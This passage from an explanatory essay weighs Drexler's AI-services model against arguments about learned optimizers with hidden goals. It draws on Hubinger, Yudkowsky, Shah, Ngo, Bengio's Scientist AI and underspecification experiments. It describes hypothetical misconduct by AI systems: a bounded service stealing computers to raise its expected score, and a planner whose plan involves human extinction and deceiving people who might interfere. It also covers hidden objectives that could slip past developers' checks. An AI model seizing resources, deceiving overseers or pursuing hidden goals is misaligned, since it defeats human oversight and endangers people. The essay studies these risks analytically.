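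The other place is in the middle of the chain, where a service designs other services. Such a service is supposed to search for good designs, but it may search by its own criterion. Suppose a company trains a builder by testing the translators it produces, always on news articles. The builder might have learned to look for translators that handle news well. When somebody later orders a translator for medical records, the builder may still select designs that are good at news, and its mistaken criterion becomes the training objective for the new translator. That translator could then match that objective perfectly, and an inspector who compared it only with the objective would find nothing wrong.

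Drexler's model does provide a defense here, because people take part at every layer, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, and can check each product against what they wanted. A single system that does everything would hide these intermediate products. However, the checks only help if they include cases where the two criteria disagree, so the company in the example would need to think of testing on medical records.

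### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

Hubinger and colleagues say they don't know whether future systems will contain dangerous learned optimizers. Yudkowsky is much more confident. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal, he claims in item 16 that training very hard on an exact objective does not produce a system that pursues that objective in new environments. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that also supported the work of Hubinger and colleagues.)

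Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for the single, simple goal of passing on their genes, but humans do not explicitly pursue that goal, as their invention of contraception shows. Yudkowsky calls this the only case we know about, and also sees deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again. A limited search finds some solutions before others, and he thinks the first ones to score well will not be the ones that aim at the score.

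Item 16 is about what a learned optimizer pursues, so it is a problem for a service only if the service is itself a learned optimizer. The case for that premise comes from other items on the list. According to item 8, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method of driving a red car also works on a blue car. Item 22 is the claim that a fairly simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, and that this is why general intelligence exists instead of many unrelated special-purpose solutions.

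The car example correctly shows that a narrow set of training cases doesn't guarantee narrow abilities. But color makes no difference to driving, so a system would need extra machinery to fail on blue cars. Drexler's examples are pairs like translation and route planning, where learning one ability doesn't provide the other. Yudkowsky's argument covers such pairs only if the simple core from item 22 exists and is the easiest solution for training to find even when the task is bounded, which he asserts more than he argues for.

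Evolution is also weak support for a claim about bounded tasks, because it selected organisms for survival and reproduction in an open world, with no limit on what counted. Hubinger and colleagues use the same analogy but say in a footnote that they don't expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. They also point out that evolution shapes the brain indirectly, through a limited amount of DNA, which creates pressure for compact general mechanisms, while gradient descent sets each parameter directly. Yudkowsky expected the objection and thinks it gives too much weight to other considerations and too little to the one observed case. That case proves that hard optimization can produce a general problem-solver with goals of its own, but it is very little evidence of how often that happens, particularly when the known differences between evolution and machine learning are this large.

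### What Hubinger and colleagues concede

Hubinger and colleagues agree with Drexler about part of the remedy. They recommend restricted tasks and separate services, and think this approach might still be competitive with general systems.

The toy model, with the same invented cost x², illustrates what this might take. Splitting one service with 100 cases into 25 services with four cases each reduces the search in each from 50 bits to 2. With 10,000 bits of training shared equally, each small service gets 400 bits and reaches a total of 101 per case, compared with 125 for the single service. Matching 125 takes 12,400 bits of training, or 24 percent more. The proportional increase is much larger when training is scarce. If the single service had only 100 bits of training, matching its total of 10 per case would take 900 bits, nine times as much. The calculation also assumes that something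 sends each case to the right service and that the cases divide neatly, though it's hard to see what the four cases would be for open-ended translation.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest, citing Drexler, that strong optimization during training might prevent strong optimization inside the finished system, because training would leave little for run-time search to do. This is very close to Drexler's own position, and the toy model partly supports it. With four cases and 10,000 bits of training, search contributes 2 bits out of 2,501. Its contribution doesn't fall to zero, though, unless a fixed overhead or some other penalty counts against the searcher. The amount of training needed to make search unimportant also grows quickly with the number of cases.

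Their third suggestion is to build the search in by hand, as AlphaZero's developers did. A network that already has a good tree search gains less from learning another one. Programmers can also see the search they wrote, and may be able to specify or directly train its objective. A trained objective could still go wrong in situations unlike those in training.

### Arguing without a definition

Optimizers have no precise definition, which affects this whole case. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and defended the paper's reliance on internal search. But "search" is also hard to define. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 forum post, points out that some algorithms are unambiguously searches, but that once one considers everything a network might learn, it becomes clear that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

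This makes predictions about learned optimizers hard to test. A network might consider two options briefly, or run thousands of partial comparisons in parallel without forming a complete plan. The toy model assigns a number x to each of these processes, but no existing method measures x.

Abram Demski agrees that "internal search" is too vague for formal work. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), he replies that the paper's arguments about evolution and training are "merely illustrative", and that people who try to block them one by one have misunderstood the problem. He thinks the core problem is that nobody has a good argument for ruling out learned optimizers with harmful objectives. He suggests that researchers choose working definitions to suit the danger they want to exclude. A definition could be based on any serious failure on new cases, a large amount of inference while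 the system runs, or an explicit representation of goals. He accepts definitions that cover too much, because ruling out everything they cover also rules out the harmful cases.

Demski's own version of the argument assumes little beyond selection. A rich space of possible systems contains some harmful learned optimizers, even if they are rare. A powerful search over that space keeps only the very few systems that score best. Some of the harmful ones score very well, so the search may select one.

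Drexler finds it reassuring that so few systems survive selection, while Demski wants a reason to think that the survivors are harmless. But Demski gives no probability that they are harmful, and his argument doesn't show that optimizing harder makes matters worse. Each further bit of selection makes the developers safer if harmful systems are rarer among the top scorers than among mediocre ones, and less safe if they are more common. Drexler's penalties on resources and side effects are meant to make harmful systems rarer among the top scorers, and whether they succeed depends on how they affect the search.

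## Positions between the two

### Whether services stay separate

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who published a summary of Drexler's report in 2019, agrees with Drexler that current machine learning optimizes systems for particular tasks and that this strongly constrains their behavior. But people can also enter an unfamiliar domain and quickly become good at it. Shah suspects that the classic worries about AI agents concern this kind of optimization, which he says he doesn't understand well.

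Shah and Drexler exchanged emails after the summary appeared, and their main disagreement was over whether services will stay separate. Shah holds that for any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model size, one opaque, integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services. He means only performance on the task, and expects the collection to cope better with situations unlike its training.

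Drexler replied that end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system to improve one final result, is possible only where there is one such result, and a broad set of tasks has many. He expects few useful direct links between organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, and thinks this is due to the tasks themselves. Shah attributed the lack of links to the limits of human minds, but admitted that he didn't know how to argue the point further. A reader proposed testing this by connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, and seeing how strong the connections become. Google's 12-pair translation network is some evidence for Shah, since the language pairs shared machinery with little loss in quality, but two language pairs have far more in common than playing Mario and translating Greek.

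Several of Drexler's safeguards depend on boundaries between services. Developers can't withhold information from one service, or watch its calls to another, once training has merged the two. Shah still finds it reasonable to predict that an integrated system trained on bounded tasks won't run broad searches for long-term plans. He would worry about learned optimizers inside it, and said he didn't know Drexler's view of this.

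Shah reviewed his summary two years later and restated the prediction to say that structured systems do better while computing power, data and model size are limited, and integrated ones do better above some threshold, which is higher for harder tasks. So structured systems should always perform the most complex tasks that AI can manage, while integrated systems keep replacing them on simpler ones. He expected this to continue until AI reached human level and a little beyond. Translation fits the pattern fairly well. General language models now compete with dedicated systems, and the 2026 competition entry adds hand-designed rounds of drafting and voting to such models.

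The review criticizes Drexler's separation of learning from competence more strongly. A system that must learn about a domain before acting in it might still learn unnoticed. In Shah's example, a system planning to engineer a pandemic reads genetics textbooks until it is confident of success, without making any failed attempts. A penalty on unused abilities during training can't remove an ability that the system acquires afterward. Drexler's frozen services would have to do all this reading within a single job, which is an obstacle for a translation service but much less of one for a research service that works for a week.

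### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on CAIS* (2019) after discussing the Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model with Drexler over several months. He expects services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system surpasses people at nearly everything. But he objects that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

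Combining weak services requires dividing tasks among them, and Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide cleanly. To write his post, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and which kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the post. He doesn't object to modules themselves, but he thinks it would be very uncompetitive to require that people specify or understand what each one does. Without that requirement, each lobe of a human brain would count as a service.

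Ngo also points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, ten narrow services would contain ten copies of the same machinery. Limited resources then favor merging them into a more general system, particularly if it can pick up new tasks without retraining. Drexler would answer that the services could call a shared service for the faculty, as they call outside tools. This works as long as the faculty can run outside the system that uses it.

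Ngo worries most about one powerful service, an overseer that combines the others to perform new tasks. It would need broad knowledge of the world, and probably training over very long episodes so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. If it pursued a goal of its own, it could use every other service to do so. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. Shah replied that he would argue the same, and they agreed that the crux was how well such tasks can be broken into smaller ones.

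Shah had already suggested splitting the work between two services in the discussion of his own summary. One thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and the other carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and he claimed at first that the combination would have no convergent instrumental subgoals. A commenter asked why an hour's limit would stop the planner from proposing a cure for cancer that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded that the subgoals would then be in the plan instead of the service. He still thought this was easier to deal with, since someone can read a plan and reject it, but the commenter was thinking of developers who remove that review for speed.

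### Would a bounded service seize resources?

Shah also argued that a service could be a rational agent in the economist's sense, one that maximizes expected utility, as long as its utility function was bounded. Ngo asked what such a service would do if it realized it could seize many more resources to fulfil that function. Holding back would be irrational by its own utility function, but seizing them would be unsafe and hard to reconcile with Drexler's "bounded resources".

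Shah answered that the AI service would seize resources, but he hoped it would have no way to seize and productively use large amounts of them within the bound. He meant a bound on time, not on how high the utility could go.

An example with invented figures shows why the choice of bound matters. Suppose a service gets utility 1 for finishing a schedule correctly and 0 otherwise. It succeeds 99 percent of the time with its own computers and 99.9 percent with stolen ones. Stealing computers raises its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999, so it steals them. The cap of 1 on its utility doesn't prevent this, because success is uncertain without the theft. A ten-minute deadline would prevent it if breaking into other computers took an hour, but a more capable service might need only two minutes.

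Drexler's penalty on resource use is a better defense here, since a penalty of more than 0.009 utility makes the theft a net loss. But it has to cover everything the service uses, including machines the developer isn't billed for. Penalizing only the use of official computers would make stolen ones more attractive.

The whole exchange assumes that the service considers its options and picks the best. Many trained systems may do nothing of the kind.

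### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge makes this the central question. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes direct optimization, which works out the best response afresh for each case, from amortized optimization, which learns from many solved cases how to map a problem to an answer. "Amortized" is the accountant's word. Collecting the solutions and learning from them is expensive, but the expense is spread over all the later cases, each of which is then cheap. In simplified notation:

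direct: y = argmax over y of U(x, y), solved again for every x

amortized: θ\* = argmin over θ of Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), solved once; then y = f_θ\*(x)

Here x is a case, y is a response, and U is the value of that response. The pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the solved cases, and f_θ is a network with parameters θ. A chess program that searches through moves uses the first line. A network that maps a position directly to a move uses the second, which doesn't contain U. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of solved examples, can also produce an amortized system. Training uses the rewards to adjust the parameters, and afterward the system repeats and generalizes the behavior that was rewarded.

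With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer finds the best possible answer, while the amortized one perfectly models the solutions in its data, which may be much worse than the best answer. Millidge gives the example of asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contains no such book, so improving the model only makes it better at producing what people today would write if they were guessing.

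Millidge's argument is a version of Drexler's claim under a different condition. A direct optimizer with more computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behavior. An amortized optimizer uses the extra power to fit its data more closely, so if the data make unsafe behavior unlikely, more optimization should make the system safer. The main remaining risk is that the system generalizes wrongly to new cases. One reader objected that developers of reinforcement learning systems mostly spend extra computation on generating more experience, so the data grow with the computation and may come to include almost anything the system could try. This objection seems right, and it limits Millidge's argument to data that people have fixed or checked.

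Millidge expects advanced AI to combine direct and amortized optimization, mostly amortized, as people seem to. He restates the question of learned optimizers as whether amortized training will build a direct optimizer inside the network, and says he is "pretty uncertain" about the answer. In 2022 he thought that one pass through a typical network had too few steps and too little branching for powerful search. A reader thought this too confident, because nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires. Millidge himself noted that a language model could get around the limit by spreading a search over many passes, because it reads its own earlier output. Models now routinely reason at length before answering, so the limit on a single pass is less reassuring than it was.

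### An exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. The same odds would result if each player drew a number of random strategies proportional to its compute and the player with the best strategy won. Each doubling of compute would then be worth one bit of selection. Jones thinks this agreement may be a coincidence.

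On the 9×9 board, he then varied the size of the tree search at run time from 1 position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the run-time compute needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position. He had expected search to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that training could replace it so easily. He explained this by the difference behind Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, which is that search has to improve only the case at hand while training has to improve all cases.

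The exchange rate says something about how much search a developer should want. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, equal performance requires

run-time compute per move ∝ (training compute)^−1.18

Suppose a developer wants to reach a given strength of play with the least total compute, counting training once and search on every move. Total compute is lowest when training uses 1.18 times as much compute as all the later search combined. If customers make 100 times as many moves, the minimum shifts to about 8 times as much training and a twelfth as much search per move. This extends Jones's result and is not in his paper, but it favors Drexler's position, because the more widely people use a service, the more its developer gains by moving optimization from the running system into training.

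But Jones could measure only the search that programmers wrote. Any search a network had learned to do internally would count as part of an ordinary pass through it. Each step up in board size also required about seven times as much training compute for perfect play.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyzed some of Jones's Hex data and found that a fitted curve accurately predicted the effect of larger searches when the network's training was held fixed. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites Jones for the trade-off between training and run-time compute. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws several candidate answers and a reward model scores them and picks one. In this model, extra candidates are a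 better use of compute than extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. So there is little reason to expect the rate of 15 to 10 found in Hex to hold for translation.

### A predictor with one right answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system in which more optimization is supposed to leave less room for hidden aims. One part generates theories that explain a body of data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The laws of probability determine one correct answer to each consistent question, given the data and a prior (the probability of each theory before seeing the data). The training objective therefore has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it.

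Uniqueness matters because a system with several equally good answers could choose among them for reasons of its own. Bengio and colleagues find such a gap in the definition of conditional probability:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B)

If B is impossible, a probability conditional on B is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the objective. The proposed remedy is for the system to reject such questions. The objective can also allow several answers when predictions are self-fulfilling. An election forecast can influence the result, so more than one forecast might come true if published. The remedy proposed for this is to ask what would happen if nobody acted on the answer.

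This revives Drexler's claim and drops the need for a narrow subject. The predictor may know about everything, but each job ends with a probability, and training gives no credit for what people do with it. The objective also fixes every answer, so two perfectly trained predictors would behave identically even if they worked differently inside. (Whether real training objectives have unique optima is a separate question.)

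The 2025 paper also makes an argument similar to Drexler's about resource use. The prior favors short theories, so 10 extra bits of hidden instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable. The network that does the calculations never has enough computing power, so planning a takeover would make its predictions worse somewhere else. Only the shortage of computing power acts on the network itself. The length penalty applies to theories about the world, and a learned optimizer in the network's parameters would not have to appear in any of them.

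Real training stops short of the perfect solution. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to pursue the proposal, addressed this in a formal safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never select a predictor for the consequences of using its predictions. They record ordinary text as "someone wrote X", so that the predictor has to explain what people say and isn't rewarded for imitating them. A separate check, which relies on the same predictor, withholds any answer that seems too likely to cause harm. Their theorem then says:

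probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favors some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share among predictors with similar loss. They expect R to be tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk. If it took 40, and a random predictor made each with probability one half, R would be about one in a trillion. If C were a thousand, the bound would still be about one in a billion.

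The main objection is that a learned optimizer could produce all 40 underestimates from one internal objective, without 40 separate coincidences. If the machinery behind that objective also helped with prediction, training might favor it strongly. C would then be enormous and the bound would be uninformative. Bengio and colleagues answer that the harmful pattern remains rare however it arises, and that training without feedback from consequences could favor it only by accident. But Hubinger and colleagues predict exactly this kind of accident, and the theorem assumes a limit on C. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect a small C, but concede that an optimizer hidden in the network's parameters remains a concern.

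A near-perfect average score wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose the correct probability of some harm is 50 percent and the predictor answers 1 percent. On the usual logarithmic score, this error adds about 2.3 bits to the expected loss on that question. If only one question in a billion is like this, and the objective averages over all of them, the error raises the overall loss by about 2.3 billionths of a bit. Optimization pushes against the error, but far too weakly for any realistic amount of training to remove it. To correct it, developers would have to find the dangerous questions and give them more weight.

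Critics also raise practical objections. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, reports that they doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. Customers also want agents, and Bengio now believes that developers can turn the predictor into one without losing its guarantees. The 2026 theorem covers only the predictor and its check, and leaves the safety of agents built on top of them to other work.

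## Whether optimizing for a task fixes the system or only its scores

Bengio and colleagues wanted a training objective with a single best solution, because a tie would leave room for hidden aims. Drexler's argument depends on a similar condition. Drexler writes that full optimization typically yields a unique maximum score and also "robust constraints on the system itself". A maximum score is unique by definition, but the constraints don't follow from that, because many different systems might reach the same score.

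### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a system receives two numbers, a and b, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁a + w₂b

Suppose a system outputs a weighted sum of two inputs, a and b. In training, a and b are always equal and the correct output is a, so any two weights that sum to 1 give a perfect score. The weights (1, 0) copy the first input, (0, 1) copy the second, and (0.5, 0.5) average them. On the new input (1, −1), these three systems output 1, −1 and 0. The weights (7, −6) also give a perfect score in training, but they output 13 on the new input.

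Training longer doesn't fix the output on (1, −1). The two inputs are equal in every training example, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. That difference is the output on (1, −1). If the weights start at (0.3, −0.1), training moves them to (0.7, 0.3), and the output on (1, −1) stays at 0.4.

A penalty term can break the tie. A small penalty on the squares of the weights picks (0.5, 0.5), whose squares sum to 0.5, over (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose squares sum to 1. A penalty on using the second input picks (1, 0). Drexler asks for costs in the objective, and here they do constrain the system. But the penalty on size, though an ordinary one, picks a system that gets the input (1, −1) wrong. A single training case in which the inputs differ, such as (1, 0) with the answer 1, would have forced the right weights without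 any penalty.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different systems that do about equally well on new cases like those used in training. One of their examples, genetic risk scores, is close to the two-input case. These scores add up weighted contributions from many gene variants, some of which nearly always occur together, so developers group those variants and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores did about equally well on British participants in a large medical database but varied far more on other participants. A score's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (correlation 0.135, where 1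 would mean the same order).

Models that fit the same data equally well can also make very different predictions. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. In an invented example, one epidemic has β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another has β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, but in the standard model the first peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5 percent.

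### Training the same network many times

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, varying only the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on a huge collection of photographs, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a smaller dataset. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between runs.

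| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |

Copies of a network that score almost the same on ordinary photographs can differ by several points on pixelated ones, and their ordinary scores barely help predict which will do better. BiT is much stronger than ResNet-50, and its runs vary less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. This comparison is rough because ResNet-50 gets so few altered-contrast images right that its scores have little room to vary, and because all the BiT runs started from the same trained network.

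On individual photographs, the stronger networks agreed more often. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16 percent of ordinary test images on average, and two copies of BiT to 6.4 percent. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the rates were 51 and 25 percent. This is evidence for Drexler's view, though some of the extra agreement comes from higher accuracy alone, since two systems that are usually right have fewer chances to disagree.

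The problem occurs even in very narrow tasks, such as checking photographs of retinas for diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten systems for this task that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy varied more between the systems on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On new examples from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent,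 and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1 percent of the labels.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to catch rules of thumb, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. In one part of the test, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent.

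So the task fixed the copies' scores to within about a point but barely constrained how they handled a basic piece of grammar. But the copies were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories, and sometimes they were consistently wrong. When the first sentence was passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor") and the second was "The student stopped the doctor", no copy scored above 4 percent.

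D'Amour and colleagues distinguish training data that reward a bad rule from data that can't separate a good rule from a bad one. In the first case, every run should learn the bad rule, and harder optimization makes that more certain. They mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. In the second case, different runs learn different rules. BERT's failures with passives look like the first problem and its failures with swapped subjects like the second, although the shared starting weights could also explain why all the copies failed on passives.

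The copies that passed also seem to differ from those that failed in more than a few borderline decisions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work by Juneja and colleagues found the two groups in separate basins of the loss landscape (the loss is the error that training minimizes). Gradually changing the parameters of a copy in one group into those of a copy in the other raises the loss along the way. More training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to turn a copy that relies on shared words into one that understands word order.

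A bigger network doesn't always train more consistently. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. After removing variation due to the choice of test examples, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller network and 2.08 for the larger. The cause was unstable training. This is a failure to optimize rather than a tie between optimal systems, but a developer who trains only once can't easily tell the two apart.

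These results don't bear on Drexler's claim that abilities far from the task will be absent, since McCoy's classifiers could output only three labels. They do count against the idea that strong optimization determines behavior on inputs that resemble the task but weren't represented in training. These networks are also small and old, and a current language model is trained on so many more sentences that we shouldn't expect it to get the doctor and lawyer example wrong. But extra data resolves only the ambiguities it covers, and a developer still has to find out which ones remain.

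### Ties at the lowest possible loss

Drexler could reply that 84 percent is a long way from full optimization, and that the remaining differences might disappear at the optimum. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested almost exactly this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained networks to fill in hidden words in artificial text. Because they had written the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest loss any system could reach. They then tested how well a simple classifier could learn to predict facts about a sentence's grammar from each network's internal representation, the numbers the network computes from that sentence.

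For text from one artificial grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196:

| System | Loss | Grammar task A (%) | Grammar task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The second system had an extra training objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks without raising its loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical system whose internal representation contains only the correct probabilities for the hidden words. It has the best possible score on the task it was made for and the worst results on the other two. So a system can be optimal at a task and contain very little that helps with other tasks, as Drexler would hope, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a system.

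Ordinary training tended to produce solutions that transfer to other tasks. Larger networks with almost the same loss as smaller ones did better on the grammar tasks, by 6.9 points for this text and by 4.5 and 2.0 points for two other kinds of text. Accuracy on these tasks also kept rising after the loss had stopped improving. Here, more optimization on a fixed objective did not improve the loss but made the system more useful for other tasks.

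Liu and colleagues trace this to the randomness of training. Each step uses only a small batch of examples, so the parameters keep moving even when the average loss can't fall any further. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the parameters drift toward flatter regions, where small changes to them barely raise the loss. The normally trained network was in a flatter region than the one trained to transfer badly, with a curvature of about 8 compared with 19.

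A toy language of brackets shows why flatness might matter. Every sentence contains equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the network has to restore one that is hidden. It can count both kinds and supply whichever is missing, or combine many random features that happen to give the right answers. Both methods score perfectly. Liu and colleagues prove that a system starting from the flattest solution can almost always learn, from a handful of examples, to count the difference between left and right brackets in strings where the numbers are unequal. With ten examples, the chance of failure is at most 1 in 1,024.

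This is some of the better evidence that ordinary training favors general mechanisms among solutions that score equally well, but it is limited. The text was artificial, the extra tasks concerned the same sentences as the original task, and a representation can contain useful information without the system using it.

### Whether strong networks become alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that the internal representations of strong neural networks are becoming more alike, even when the networks' designs, data and objectives differ. It proposes that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, optimization would fix much of the system, not only its scores.

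For each item in a collection, Huh and colleagues list its neighbors, the items that a network represents most similarly to it. They do this for two networks and measure how much the lists overlap. If each list has ten items and four appear in both, the score for that item is 0.4. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a broad set of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. Huh and colleagues also compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbors among the captions matched a vision network's neighbors among the pictures.

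"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect trained networks to converge on similar representations. Each additional task rules out some representations that would have been good enough without it. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if one exists. Networks are also biased toward simple solutions, and larger networks more strongly so. This inductive bias is separate from the score, so even in this account, several representations can score equally well, and something other than the score determines which one a network learns.

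The similarity between language and vision is also modest, reaching 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

Several works are more skeptical. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the neighbor-counting measure. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), suggests that part of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because a probability distribution over events in the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

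The last objection matters less for services than the first two. A developer who wants to know whether two networks will behave alike doesn't need to know whether Plato's terms fit what they share. But the measured overlap does need to be real and to predict behavior in unfamiliar cases, which similar neighbors on Wikipedia captions don't guarantee.

### The same picture from different networks

In the BERT experiment, the copies differed on sentences that training hadn't covered. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) study a case where training covers every input. Each of their networks draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position as input and producing its color as output, so the finished picture shows the network's behavior on every input it can receive.

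One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an earlier project that evolved such networks through open-ended search. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network to draw the same skull. The two networks produce matching pictures but are very different internally. The evolved network builds the picture from relatively few parts, which it reuses wherever the same regularity occurs. The trained network splits what should be one idea into disconnected pieces and mixes up features that should be independent. Kumar and colleagues compare the trained network to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has copied the same logic into many places with small variations.

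Changing the weights reveals the difference. In networks like the evolved one, such changes are much more likely to vary an underlying concept in a sensible way. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations are equivalent in everything one observes but differ once someone intervenes. Two optimal pairs of weights in the earlier example also match until someone sets the second input separately.

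So specifying every output still doesn't determine a system's internal structure, and this result is awkward for both Drexler and Yudkowsky. Drexler expects strong optimization to leave a lean system without duplicated parts, but conventional training on one fixed target produced plenty of them. The objective didn't penalize duplication, though, so his conditions weren't met. Yudkowsky expects training to find a simple core that works everywhere, and a network that learns the same idea separately in several places hasn't found one. The evidence comes from a toy domain, with one small picture per network. Kumar and colleagues present their view of large models as a hypothesis and don't claim that gradient descent must produce such disorder.

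### What strong networks converge on

When models converge, they seem to converge on general structure. Language models whose representations were closer to those of vision networks also did better on everyday reasoning and school mathematics, neither of which involves pictures. This is weak evidence by itself, because a better model tends to be better at most things. But it fits the argument from many tasks, which requires the shared structure to be useful for all of them.

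Huh and colleagues limit that argument to systems "optimized to perform well on *many* tasks". A program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that follows highway lanes, and for any special purpose there may be shortcuts that are more efficient than an accurate picture of the world. Drexler would say something similar. But the same reasoning implies that a single easy task leaves far more solutions open than a large and varied set of tasks, so a bounded service may be less constrained by its task than a general model is by all of its tasks. A developer could narrow the range of solutions by adding tasks, which risks making the system more general, or by adding penalties, as Drexler recommends.

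In the 2024 paper, CLIP, a vision network trained on pictures paired with text, was more similar to language models than other vision networks were. The similarity fell after CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet, a bounded task that consists only of assigning each photograph to a category. Optimizing for one task had moved the network away from the shared structure, as Drexler would predict. The measurement doesn't show whether CLIP lost other abilities, or whether two copies fine-tuned this way would have become more like each other.

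## Next-token prediction, a narrow objective that produced general capabilities

Language models are the largest test so far of optimizing a system very hard for one simple objective. Developers first train them to predict the next token in a text, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. The task is bounded in Drexler's sense because the score depends only on how well the model predicts that token, not on anything that happens afterward. Yet models trained this way can summarize contracts, write programs and translate.

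### Losing bits on a sum

At each position in a training text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next:

loss in bits = −log₂(probability of the true next token)

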